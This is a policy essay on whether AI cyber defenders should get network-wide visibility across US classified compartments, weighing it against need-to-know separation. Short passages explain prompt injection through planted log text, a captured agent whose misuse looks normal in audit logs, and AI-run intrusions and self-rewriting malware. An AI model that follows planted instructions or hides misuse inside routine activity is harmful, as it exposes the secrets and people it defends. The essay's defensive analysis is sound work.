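# Need-to-know compartments versus network-wide visibility for AI cyber defenders

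## How classified programs divide access, and what a network defender needs to see

Governments protect their most sensitive information by dividing it. In the United States, someone who works on a classified program sees only the part their job requires, often on computers that other people with the same clearance cannot log in to. A spy who recruits that person, or a hacker who steals their password, gets only that part. Network defenders do nearly the opposite. They pull records from as many machines as they can into one place and search them together, because an intruder who moves from machine to machine may leave only a small trace on each. AI systems now do a growing share of this work and can read far more records than a team of analysts can.

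If each part of a classified program keeps its own defender and records, an intruder may pass through several parts without any one defender noticing. Letting a single AI system read all the records gives it a wider view of the program than almost any human employee has, and anyone who captures the system gets that view too. Intelligence agencies and weapons programs already face this tradeoff. A state-backed project to train advanced AI models would face it as well, since foreign intelligence services would have strong reasons to try to steal the models.

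### Clearances, compartments and administrators

Executive Order 13526, which the White House issued in December 2009, sets three conditions for access to classified information in the United States. An agency must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a need-to-know. Eligibility, usually called a clearance, extends up to a set level, which is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Need-to-know is narrower. Someone in the executive branch must have determined that the person requires the specific information for a lawful government task, so even a Top Secret clearance isn't enough by itself to see any classified information.

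For ordinary classified material, need-to-know is mostly a judgment by whoever holds the document. Two arrangements use something closer to a list of names. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that could expose particular sources and methods. Agencies keep it in separate control systems under the Director of National Intelligence, and an official must formally admit each person to each system, or "read them in". A special access program does much the same for other secrets, such as a new weapon. Under Executive Order 13526, normally only a handful of cabinet-level officials and their deputies may create one, and only if a statute requires it or if the threat to specific information is exceptional and the usual rules for its classification level are not enough. Here, "compartment" covers both arrangements and means a body of classified information, with its people and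 systems, that is closed to anyone not specifically admitted, whatever their clearance.

The Information Security Oversight Office checks how agencies across the government handle classified information, but an agency head may limit the office's access to a special access program to two people, or to the office's director alone if the program is extraordinarily sensitive. An AI system that could read across many such programs would have more access than some of the government's own overseers.

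Every compartment with a computer in it still has at least one privileged account, which can configure systems, read other users' data or change permissions. Executive Order 13526 defines access as the "ability or opportunity" to gain knowledge of classified information. Under that definition, an administrator who can reset the permissions on a file server has access to every file on it, even those the administrator never opens. The administrator has little real need to know what the files contain, because the job is to keep the server running.

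Agencies can narrow this exception by encrypting files and keeping the keys elsewhere, splitting an administrator's duties among several people, and recording what each of them does. They cannot remove it, because someone must be able to grant permissions, install software and repair the machine that holds the keys. The *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) from the National Insider Threat Task Force, an interagency body that helps agencies catch insiders who misuse their access, recommends additional monitoring for privileged users. It also advises agencies to hide the details of their monitoring plans from the chief information officer's staff, where privileged users are most concentrated. The task force's *NITTF Technical* page lists a 2016 annex on controls for privileged users among the documents unavailable to the public.

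Need-to-know has always had a gap, because the staff who maintain the machines can access data they don't need to know. An AI defender that reads everything would be another privileged account, possibly the one with the broadest access.

### What a defender collects

Telemetry means the records that machines and networks produce about their own activity. Endpoint records come from individual devices such as laptops and servers, and show which programs started, which files someone opened and which drives someone plugged in. Identity records show who logged in, from where, and who gained or lost permissions. Network records show which machine connected to which, when, and how much data passed between them. A defender may also want the contents of the packets that cross the network, and may want the source code and configuration of the network's software to find weaknesses or tampering.

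For US intelligence agencies there is a fairly exact inventory, in an appendix to ODNI's *Collection and Sharing of Audit Data* (2011), a standard from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Agencies must log successful and failed logons, the creation, opening, changing and deletion of files, copying to disks and printers, the addition or suspension of users, changes of configuration, any step up to administrator powers, and any access to the logs themselves. Each entry gives:

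- the time, by a common network clock
- the type of event
- the system it came from
- the user or process responsible
- the files or devices involved
- whether the attempt succeeded

A separate list covers events that call for a closer look, among them privileged access after hours and someone switching off the logging.

Nearly all of this is metadata, meaning facts about an activity. Content is the substance of the activity, such as the text of an email, the contents of a document or a picture of the screen. Metadata can still reveal some of that substance. The ODNI inventory includes document identifiers and file locations, and inside a compartment a folder name alone can reveal what the program is building. A full list of who logs in to what would show who works on which secret. The National Insider Threat Task Force advises agencies to classify monitoring data at the level of the most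 highly classified system it came from. An agency that follows this advice when combining records from three compartments has to protect the result at the level of the most sensitive one, and the people who run the combined store presumably need access to all three.

A central log store, which vendors call a SIEM, collects telemetry from many machines so that someone can search and compare it in one place. An AI defender is an AI system that reads telemetry, code or traffic to find intrusions, and it may also act against them. Read access lets a defender see data, and response authority lets it change systems, for example by cutting a machine off from the network or disabling an account. These powers are separate, but commercial tools tend to bundle them. Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025) defines "endpoint detection and response" as tools that combine continuous collection of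 data from devices with automated response.

The bundling matters because response authority adds to the harm an attacker can do by taking over a defender. An attacker who gains read access learns whatever the defender could read, while one who also gains response authority can lock out staff or switch off protections. In either case the defender may become a single point of compromise, meaning that taking it over gives an attacker access to many otherwise separated systems. An AI defender can also be misled by prompt injection, in which an intruder plants text in the data it reads so that it treats the text as an instruction. Much of that data is text an intruder can influence, such as file names, error messages and code comments. A misled AI defender with only read access files a false report or misses something it should have caught, while one with response authority might disable the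 wrong account.

### One stolen account in three compartments

A hypothetical case shows what combining records from different compartments can add. Compartments A, B and C belong to one program and share an underlying network and a directory of user accounts. Each has its own defender and log store, and accepts logons only from its own workstations, which are in a separate building. One administrator uses the same account to manage the file servers in all three. An intruder has stolen that account's credentials and controls one workstation in each compartment.

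On a Tuesday evening, the intruder takes the same three steps in each place: logging in to the file server, adding an account to the group that runs backups and can therefore read every file, and copying an archive to the server that sends files to off-site storage.

| Compartment | Workstation | Logon | Account added to backup group | Archive copied out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Building 1 | 20:05 | 20:31 | 20:44 |
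| B | Building 4 | 20:20 | 20:32 | 20:47 |
| C | Building 7 | 20:26 | 20:33 | 20:51 |

The defenders in A, B and C each see a real administrator, with the right password, at an approved workstation, setting up a backup. None of them sees a failed logon or any malicious software. Each could raise an alarm anyway, but suppose administrators go through this same sequence for legitimate reasons on one evening in twenty. If the defenders raised an alarm every time, there would be about 18 a year in each compartment, or about 55 across the three. Nearly all would be false, and people stop answering alarms that are almost always false.

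Comparing the three sets of records reveals two things that can't be seen in any one of them. First, commands ran under the account in Building 1 at 20:31, Building 4 at 20:32 and Building 7 at 20:33, too quickly for one person to have walked between the keyboards. Second, the same unusual sequence happened three times in one evening. If legitimate backups in the three compartments happened independently, all three would coincide on one evening in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20), or about once in 22 years.

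That figure overstates the advantage of the joined view. Legitimate maintenance is often not independent across buildings, because administrators like to do the same job everywhere on the same night, and on such a night the coincidence is not evidence of an intruder. A scheduled script might even explain the activity in the three buildings, so somebody would still have to check the maintenance calendar or call the administrator. The defender of a single compartment might also have caught the intruder alone, if it happened to know that this administrator never works evenings. I chose steps that look routine, and real intruders are often clumsier.

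In the joined view, the time, account, workstation and type of each event were enough to spot the intruder, and all four are in the ODNI inventory. File names and contents weren't needed for this, but the program would need them the next morning to work out which secrets were in the three archives.

The contradiction between Buildings 1 and 4 existed at 20:32, and the first archive left at 20:44, so a joined defender with read-only access would have twelve minutes to reach three security officers in the evening. With response authority, it could disable the account immediately, and no archive would leave. But the same authority, used by mistake or by someone who had captured the defender, would lock the administrator out of all three compartments at once.

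### What US rules require on classified networks

Compartments are meant to be monitored. In October 2011, the year after WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of US military and diplomatic files, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011). It requires every agency that operates or uses a classified network to run a program to detect insider threats, under minimum standards that bind the whole executive branch.

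Those standards followed in November 2012, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* reprints them. Agencies must be able to monitor user activity on all classified networks, and that clause has no exception for compartments. But agencies need not pool everything they see. An insider threat program may have to request particularly sensitive information, such as material from a special access program, through a senior official.

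To detect misuse by insiders, user activity monitoring records what identified individuals do on a network in much more detail than ordinary logs do. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017), agencies must be able to capture keystrokes, the full content of applications such as email and chat, screenshots, and copies of files as they move or change names, and to tie all of it to a specific user. On paper, the government already records far more inside compartments than the three-building example called for.

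In practice, agencies have had difficulty deploying these tools on some network segments, especially those of special access programs, and several have added local auditing to make up for the gaps, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's 2024 guide. The guide also reports that more mature programs move monitoring data from several networks into one protected enclave and analyze it there, which in effect gives their analysts a joined view. Some programs have supervisors or outside staff review what the analysts look at. However, this monitoring is aimed at employees, and some programs keep it separate from the staff who run and defend the network so that they can monitor those staff too. The analysts with the joined view may therefore work in a different office from the people hunting for foreign hackers.

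The ODNI standard on audit data is similar. Intelligence agencies must collect audit records and share signs of a possible insider threat with every organization responsible for detecting it. But when a record identifies a user, they may share only what the particular concern requires, and only staff who need audit data for their work may see it. The standard also requires a review of the data at least once a week, whereas the intruder in the example finished in 46 minutes. This version of the standard dates from 2011 and was released by ODNI in 2016. It is unclear from the public record whether a later version has replaced it.

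Central authority over these systems has changed hands more than once. National Security Memorandum 8, the White House's *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community Systems* (2022), gave the National Security Agency more authority over national security systems, the legal category that includes classified networks. The NSA could direct agencies to act against specific threats, and agencies had to report incidents to it, according to Defense Daily at the time. The NSA's cybersecurity director, Rob Joyce, welcomed "the necessary cybersecurity visibility into our most important systems" in the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *President Biden Signs Cybersecurity National Security Memorandum*.

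President Trump rescinded that memorandum on June 12, 2026, in the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), known as NSPM-12. The NSA can still issue emergency directives. It may also examine classified systems for weaknesses without the owning agency's consent, but it must first advise that agency's chief information officer. NSPM-12 does not, however, create a standing feed of every agency's telemetry.

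NSPM-12 leaves two matters unsettled. It rescinded an older directive on which part of Executive Order 13587 rests, but by its terms it does not implicitly change existing executive orders, so the duty to run insider threat programs appears to stand. It also requires the Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that writes the detailed rules, to review all of its policies within 90 days and to rescind or harmonize the ones it identified within another 90. Those policies include the directive that defines user activity monitoring. If the committee used all of that time, the second period ends on December 9, 2026.

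For civilian agencies the government has gone much further toward a joined view. Executive Order 14144, of January 2025, directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop the ability to get timely data from the endpoint tools of civilian agencies. One stated aim is to find campaigns that hit several agencies at once and move sideways between them, which is the three-compartment problem on a larger scale. The text in the Federal Register comes with a long list of limits:

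- CISA must give agencies advance notice when it reaches directly into their tools, and in some cases an agency may send the data instead.
- CISA's access must follow least privilege, the principle that each user or system gets only the minimum it needs for its function.
- CISA may change an agency's systems only when threat hunting requires it, unless the agency authorizes more.
- The Justice Department must agree to special terms before the scheme applies to its networks, and no agency has to hand over information that a court has ordered it to protect.

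President Trump cut much of that order in June 2025, in the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), but he kept this provision, moving it from section 3(c) to section 3(a) with two small cuts. The amendment removed a background sentence about an earlier order on sharing threat information. It also removed the word "novel", so CISA now hunts for cyber threats in general, not only new ones.

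None of this applies to classified networks. The original order exempted national security systems but told the Secretary of Defense to develop matching requirements for them. The 2025 amendment restated the exemption. When the White House adapted the amended order to classified systems in NSPM-12, it carried over measures on cloud configuration and secure communications but nothing equivalent to CISA's access to endpoints. Even the request for secure cloud settings excludes providers that support compartmented intelligence missions.

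The newest order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, keeps the same division. In the order, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump told CISA to establish or expand programs that improve AI-enabled defensive tools. He told the committee to prioritize cyber defense of national security systems by "appropriate and expeditious action". That action could include using an AI defender on classified networks, but the order doesn't specify what one may read there.

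### The dispute

Agencies already have to record what happens inside compartments, so the argument is about who may combine those records, in how much detail, and with what power to act.

If nobody joins records across compartments, each compartment's defender works alone. Otherwise, the joiner could be an office inside one agency, as in the more mature insider threat programs, a central body like CISA, or an AI system working for any of these. The joiner might see only times, accounts and event types, which were enough in the example, or also file names, code, packet contents and keystrokes. It could be allowed to raise an alarm, to disable an account in one compartment, or to act in all compartments at once.

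These choices can be made separately, though people on both sides tend to argue about "visibility" as if it were one thing. An agency could let a single system compare timestamps across fifty compartments without giving it the power to act in any of them. It could also give each of fifty defenders full access to the content of one compartment and the power to shut it down, while no one could see that the same stolen account had been used in all fifty.

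## The case for letting AI defenders see the whole network

Most of the officials who argue for wide visibility run large networks and worry about how long an intruder can go unnoticed. "We need to know we were compromised in minutes and not months," Adm. Frank Bradley, who commands US Special Operations Command, told an intelligence conference in August 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026), he doesn't think people can do that by reviewing logs by hand during a crisis. He expects attackers to use AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, and he wants "agentic defense against agentic offense".

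Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, a former head of Army Cyber Command, described the problem for incident responders in *Big Data Enables Artificial Intelligence on Army Networks*, an interview with the magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association. Her command sometimes had to respond to incidents on Army networks that other organizations ran separately, and those networks might lack the right sensors or enough data. "It's like walking into an empty room," she said. Barrett also wanted the data to confirm that an intruder was *not* in the network, which she thought at least as valuable as finding one. If defenders discover a stolen account in compartment A, they will want to know the same night whether B and C are clean, and only someone who can see into B and C can tell them.

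Officials usually make these points about military and intelligence networks in general, and rarely about compartments in particular. Together, though, their remarks form an argument that would also apply to compartments. Intruders cross boundaries, and each of their actions can look normal to someone watching only one side. Intruders who use AI also move faster than people can pass reports across. So one system has to see both sides and be able to act immediately.

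### Why a divided view favors the intruder

Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defense command, thinks AI has made boundaries easier to cross. He said in September 2026 that defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but an attacker with AI can chain together flaws that seem insignificant (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, 2026). For example, a file server in compartment A might accept old passwords, A and B might share a print server, and a backup account in B might have more permissions than it needs. Each owner would rank their own flaw as minor, and only someone who can see all three would notice that they form a route from A into B.

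Once inside a network, a careful intruder often uses the legitimate software already on the machines, a practice known as living off the land. Human attackers who do this tend to develop habits that defenders learn to recognize. In a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to be harder to recognize, because an agent can vary its methods, keep each action below the level that triggers an alarm, and blend in with the AI agents an organization already uses to run its computers. They conclude that no single point of observation will be enough. They were writing about AI companies, cloud platforms and whole industries rather than compartments, and their main remedy for the scattered evidence is an exchange where organizations pool warning signs. That supports combining records, but it is much more limited than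 letting one system read everything.

Some arithmetic shows why weak signs are worth pooling. Suppose the odds that an intruder controls a particular account tonight are 1 to 10,000. The account then does six slightly odd things, each ten times as likely to come from an intruder as from the account's owner, so each one multiplies the odds by ten. If the six are spread evenly over three compartments, each defender sees two and arrives at odds of 1 to 100. About 99 percent of alarms raised on that evidence would be false. A defender that sees all six arrives at odds of 100 to 1 in favor of an intruder. (The six signs have to be independent for this to work. One maintenance job could produce all of them.)

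The same argument also counts against a compromise in which each compartment's defender passes on only what looks suspicious. At 1 to 100, a sensible local defender would pass on nothing. To pass on the right events, it would have to know which routine ones mattered before seeing the events elsewhere that made them matter.

One campaign shows the value of a wide view. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored, using its Claude Code agent to try to break into about 30 organizations. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Each target could at best see its own part of the campaign, but Anthropic could see more because the attackers were using its model. If attackers run an open model on private machines, no company has that view, and defenders have to find the campaign in the victims'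 networks.

The same report has evidence on the speed of attacks. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could each complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help, although the networks were small and weakly defended. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that the fastest 25% of attacks in 2025 got data out four times as fast as a year earlier.

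Warnings between agencies have traveled more slowly. "We have to make the phone calls," Sue Dorr, then ODNI's chief information officer, told an earlier intelligence conference, according to GovCIO Media's *Intel CIOs Tout Zero Trust Efforts for Cyber Defenses*. ODNI and the Defense Intelligence Agency run a Security Coordination Center that passes on warnings. A warning about a compartment is presumably harder to pass on, because the caller must first find someone cleared to hear it. Investigators without a central log store then have to log in to each machine and collect the records by hand, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) describes in its guidance on such stores.

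A long intrusion gives defenders many chances to detect it. If each of 32 steps carries a 5 percent chance of discovery, the intruder goes unnoticed about 19 percent of the time. At 10 percent a step, that falls to about 3 percent. But separate defenders who each caught 10 percent of the steps in their own compartments would do as well as a single defender who saw the whole network and caught steps at the same rate. Network-wide visibility helps only if it makes each step more likely to be detected, and experiments are needed to measure by how much. Defenders also have to discover the intrusion early enough for someone to stop the remaining steps.

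Supporters usually want AI defenders to have the authority to respond to threats as well as the wide view. Mark Chatelain, chief information officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, wants systems that find threats in telemetry and respond within microseconds, according to GovCIO Media's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*. No person can approve an action in that time. Townes, an Army identity official, made a similar point about user accounts, telling Federal News Network (2025) that the Army's central identity program has a kill switch "because we are managing everything together".

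The case for letting AI defenders act is weaker than the case for letting them see the whole network. In the three-building example, twelve minutes might have been enough for a duty officer with a phone and a list of numbers to respond. But a duty officer would be too slow against an intruder who needs only seconds, and supporters are planning for that kind of intruder.

### What the Army and the intelligence agencies are building

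Of the publicly known efforts, the Army's is furthest along. Earlier in 2026 it brought 14 companies to the Pentagon and asked them how it should respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. Officials kept three of the roughly 20 ideas that resulted. One of them, Project Griffin, is meant to produce a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON).

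IRON would take in alerts from the Army's security tools in near real time and separate real threats from false alarms. When an intruder's behavior crossed a set threshold, IRON would isolate a machine, block traffic or take another action through tools the Army already has, such as Microsoft Defender. It would open or update a service ticket for every action so that people could audit it later. Its commands fall into seven types so far, from temporary firewall blocks to patching, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*.

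The Army also asked for several controls on the system:

- Administrators can set, change and audit the confidence thresholds that decide how strongly IRON may respond.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending actions at the higher response levels within seconds.
- An "undo" function reverses commands that the agents have already sent.

These are sensible requirements, but an undo function can't reverse what happened while a wrong command was in force. Stanton worries about a soldier under fire whose radio depends on a setting that an agent has just changed. If operators don't know what an agent is doing, he said, "you're not unleashing an agent on a network for which I'm responsible". Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, wants responses at machine speed but warned that vulnerable agents would give adversaries something new to attack.

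IRON's inputs matter as much as its capabilities. In the solicitation quoted in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, IRON starts from security alerts. A system that read only alerts would have missed the intruder in the three-building example, because no local defender raised one. DefenseScoop describes the input more broadly, as feeds from the Army's sensors, and with those IRON might have caught the intruder. Griffin is a small pilot for now. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to work on it for a combined $2.6 million.

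Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with eight to ten people, who build AI agents for particular jobs, such as analyzing a suspect machine. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reports that by August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" searching the Pentagon's network every day. By October the task force had mapped out an entire cyber protection team made of agents. The agents practice in a sealed test environment, then work in the Army's network while people check and retrain them. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that so far none had strayed and that he means to loosen the guardrails step by step. In August he said that humans still carried all the risk.

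Gabriel Nimbus, a data platform that stores raw records from across the Army's networks, is older than either project and is the closest thing the Army has to a joined view. Under Barrett, the number of devices sending it logs in near real time doubled. She also described a campaign to fold small, separately run networks into one, partly so that her command could see them. The Army now uses the platform for network defense, threat hunting and user activity monitoring. Some insider threat programs keep that monitoring away from network defenders, so having both on one platform is a step toward a single view, even if the Army limits which analysts can open which records. A newer layer called NimbusAI lets soldiers query the data in ordinary language.

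In a parallel effort, ODNI has expanded automated threat hunting across the intelligence agencies' networks, according to its *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026).

| Effort | What it reads | Power to act | Networks officials have named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Griffin (IRON) | Security alerts, possibly wider sensor feeds | Automatic, within thresholds | The Army's part of the Pentagon's network |
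| Task Force Lexington | No public list | Agents work under human oversight | The Pentagon's network, especially the Army's part |
| Gabriel Nimbus | Raw records, including user activity monitoring | Soldiers decide how to respond | Unclassified and Secret, with Top Secret planned in 2021 |
| ODNI threat hunting | No public list | Supports detection and response | Intelligence agencies' networks |

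The Gabriel Nimbus entry comes from AFCEA's *Technology at the Heart of Army Defensive Cyber Improvements* (2021), and it is unclear whether the Top Secret version went into service. Officials don't say in these accounts whether any of the four efforts reaches inside compartments. The Pentagon's network has classified parts, and the intelligence agencies handle compartmented material every day, so ODNI's hunters probably work close to it. But a tool can run on a Top Secret network without having access to its compartments, and special access programs may keep their systems entirely separate.

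The officials who want speed also stop short of arguing for network-wide visibility. Douglas Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, has called knowing what hardware and software an agency owns, and where it operates, "one of the most fundamental questions" in security. Such an inventory gives only limited visibility, because it shows that a server exists but not what is on it. Cossa also said that security policy has gone from giving the least access possible to giving an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently", but he described this as a challenge. His answer was a common identity system that would let agencies decide exactly which data each agent gets. He said the government doesn't yet have one that works across agencies, and planned to start testing tools in the fall of 2026.

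Bradley asked for warning in minutes, but in the same speech he also backed compartmented access and need-to-know rules to contain the damage from one person's mistake. Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that about 600 organizations connect to JWICS, the intelligence agencies' shared network, and wants clear boundaries on agents there so that one system's actions don't cascade through the rest. None of these three has called for a single AI system that reads every compartment. Their arguments about speed justify such a system only if nothing narrower would work.

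### What code and traffic add to logs

Metadata was enough to expose the intruder in the three-building example, but supporters of full access can reply that this intruder was easy to catch.

A log can record that a program ran, along with its name and perhaps its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. It usually doesn't show what the program was written to do. In 2025 Google's threat researchers documented PROMPTFLUX, malicious software built to have an AI model rewrite its entire source code every hour. Each version would appear in the logs as a new, unknown file. A defender that could read the code might notice that every version copied the same folder to the same place. In the three-building example, it could also read the script to check whether the activity was only scheduled maintenance.

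Shared code can also link separate incidents. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the spying tools Duqu and Flame looked like separate campaigns until investigators found code they had in common, an example Mittelsteadt and colleagues use. But that code was in the malware, so the example supports sharing malware samples between compartments, not letting a defender read everything the compartments have written.

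A better reason to read a program's own code is to find its flaws before attackers do. Cossa expects agencies to be "surging patches for at least two years" as AI finds vulnerabilities. Nobody can find a chain of small flaws running through A and B by examining only A. But looking for flaws is a different job from watching logins, so one tool could examine the code under supervision and then lose its access, while another watched the logs all year.

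A traffic log might show that 40 megabytes went to the backup server at 20:44, but not whether the archive held payroll records or weapon designs. The size of a theft can also be a poor guide to its importance. SparkCat, malicious software for phones, searched victims' photos for images showing the recovery phrases to cryptocurrency wallets and sent out only those. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to do something similar with other data, sorting it on the victim's machines and sending only what matters. A theft of a few kilobytes would be hard to detect from traffic volume. To detect it by its contents, a defender would have to read the traffic. Because most traffic is encrypted, the defender would need the keys or a place on the machines at either end, and that access would let it read the secrets that the compartments exist to protect.

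### More data and more false alarms

The usual objection is that a defender who collects more also gets more false alarms. The problem grows quickly with the number of compartments. In the three-building example, an innocent coincidence came up about once in 22 years. With fifty such compartments, at least three would show the same innocent sequence on about 46 percent of evenings. A coincidence that was strong evidence in a small program would be almost no evidence in a large one, unless the defender could also check whether the same account was involved.

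Central log stores have always needed people to make them useful. Official guidance quoted in iStart's *Security agencies team up in enterprise cybersec push* says they are not "set and forget" tools and need highly skilled staff. The Army had the same trouble with Gabriel Nimbus. *Characterization and Analysis of Army Cyber Data* (Buttrey, 2018) reports that in 2018 the command collected an enormous amount of data and its operators examined "windows" of it. Collecting records from more compartments doesn't help catch an intruder if nobody looks at them.

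Supporters reply that AI removes the limit on human attention. Capt. Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, says NimbusAI "empowers one analyst to act as many", because soldiers can start from a threat the system has already identified instead of searching for one. That is plausible for a model that can read thousands of records without getting tired. But the Army hasn't published how many alarms NimbusAI handles, how many real intrusions it misses, or how often a soldier overrules it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also favor using AI to sort alarms, but their recommendation that AI companies work with defenders to develop and test tools for it suggests that they don't consider the matter settled.

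Bug hunting, a related job, offers some better evidence. In 2025, AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist swamped the programs that pay people for finding bugs. By 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were still getting many AI-written reports, but a larger share of all the reports they received described confirmed flaws than before AI. AI tools had apparently become much better at telling real flaws from imagined ones. But a maintainer can test a reported flaw by running the code, while an odd backup at half past eight is harder to check, because whether it is innocent depends on what the administrator was supposed to be doing.

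An AI defender could find that out quickly by reading the maintenance calendar, the building's door records, the administrator's email and the script, and it could do so every evening for every coincidence across fifty compartments. But it would need even more access to clear up the false alarms its wide view creates than it needed to raise them.

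## The case for keeping compartments closed to defenders as well

Compartments limit the damage a successful spy can do. If an engineer on a program with fifty compartments works for a foreign intelligence service, the program loses only the secrets that engineer could reach, even if nobody ever suspects the engineer. An AI defender that could read all fifty compartments would put that protection at risk. The alternative is to give each compartment its own defender, with full access inside it and no view outside.

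The case for keeping compartments closed to AI defenders draws on classification rules, official warnings about AI agents and the history of weapons programs. Most of this material is not about AI defenders, but its reasoning applies to them fairly well.

### Limits that work without detection

The argument starts from the premise that some intruders get through. If about 3 percent of intrusions go unnoticed, as in the better of the two 32-step cases, a foreign intelligence service that makes 20 independent attempts has about an even chance of getting through at least once.

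Detection stops an intruder only if someone recognizes the intrusion early enough and responds. A boundary between compartments limits the intruder even if that fails, for example because the intruder's methods are new or nobody is reading the alarms. The boundary can also be physical, such as hardware that caps how much data may leave an enclave. When the program does discover the intrusion, investigators can start from a list of what the breached compartment held.

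In the three-building example, the intruder could work in A, B and C because the program had given one administrator an account that opened all three. If each compartment had its own directory and administrator, the stolen password would have opened only A, leaving no pattern across buildings for a joined defender to find. Similarly, if a chain of small flaws runs through a shared print server, the program could remove the server.

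Giving each of three compartments its own administrator costs more than having one administrator for all three. It also gives a foreign intelligence service three people to try to recruit, though each can betray only one compartment. Real programs share networks, buildings and suppliers to save money, and this sharing makes the boundaries between compartments weaker in practice than in the program's design. The argument for closed compartments is strongest for a program that can afford to separate them properly.

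Someone who captures an AI defender with access to every compartment doesn't need to cross any boundaries, because the defender has already carried the records across them. This is true even if the defender can only read the records. The staff who update the system and retrain its model may have the same access.

A captured defender would also be hard to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the NSA, CISA and agencies in Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's permissions. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the audit logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent. The problem could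 be worse with a network-wide defender, because its job is to read records from every compartment all day, and an attacker's use of it to read them would look routine.

Intelligence agencies already face a similar problem with AI assistants for analysts. An assistant trained on secret files may reveal them to anyone who finds the right prompt. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told Fortune (German, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, 2026). A defender trained on fifty compartments' records would presumably carry the same risk, even after the program cut off its access.

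Several companies sell a workable fix for analysts. The model itself contains no secret information and looks things up in a library that holds only what that analyst may see. An analyst who works on Iraq gets a library with reports on Iraq but none on China. This works because the analyst's questions fall within one library. A network-wide defender has to ask whether the same account did the same thing in compartments A, B and C, and no single compartment's library contains the answer.

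### What combined logs reveal

Supporters of closed compartments can object even to a compromise that gives the defender only logs, because logs become more sensitive when someone combines them. The argument for that compromise is that times, accounts and event types were enough to expose the three-building intruder.

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how a station clerk connected two pieces of information that revealed little separately. When Feynman's group left Princeton in 1943 to work on the atomic bomb in New Mexico, they were told not to buy their train tickets at Princeton's small station, where a run of tickets to Albuquerque would look suspicious. Feynman reasoned that if everyone else bought theirs elsewhere, he could safely buy his there. The clerk said, "Oh, so all this stuff is for you!" The group had been shipping crates of instruments to Albuquerque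 through the same station for weeks, so the clerk could link them to Feynman's ticket.

Under a practice called classification by compilation, US rules say officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that is itself worth classifying and that no single item reveals. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes this wording from an earlier executive order, and NASA's current rule, *Compilation* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats it almost exactly. According to FAS, the Navy has told its classifiers to consider compilation because of the volume of data on its networks.

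Logs from inside compartments are usually classified already, so the rule doesn't strictly apply to them, but the reasoning does. Suppose compartment A is developing a sensor, B schedules a test range and C is building a missile. A's log shows that 40 people work there, and C's shows 60. Together, the logs show that six engineers work in both, which suggests that the sensor is for the missile. Activity in A and C rises whenever B reserves the range for a particular week, which reveals the date of a test. If folder names include program names, the combined logs also list the programs.

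A defender that could see the whole network would hold a list of its weaknesses, such as unpatched machines and sensors that have stopped reporting. The Pentagon typically classifies information about vulnerabilities in weapons already in use as Top Secret or higher, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. An attacker would especially want to steal a defender's ranking of the weak points in fifty compartments.

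Not everyone who works on classification accepts that a plain collection of unclassified facts should ever be classified. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article in a professional journal for classification managers, argues that an adversary can collect the same facts, so classifying the collection costs money and protects nothing. It adds that if the whole picture is secret, at least one piece must be secret too, and officials should protect that piece. The chapter also cites a puzzle about where to draw the line. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, it is unclear whether the locations of 23 or 499 should be classified.

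This is a good argument against classifying a list of published report titles, but a weaker one against classifying a joined log store. Foreign services would have to break into fifty compartments to collect their logs separately, but could get them all by breaking into the joined store. The chapter also exempts collections to which the compiler has added expert judgment. An AI defender that reports that the same six people work on A and C has added something like that judgment.

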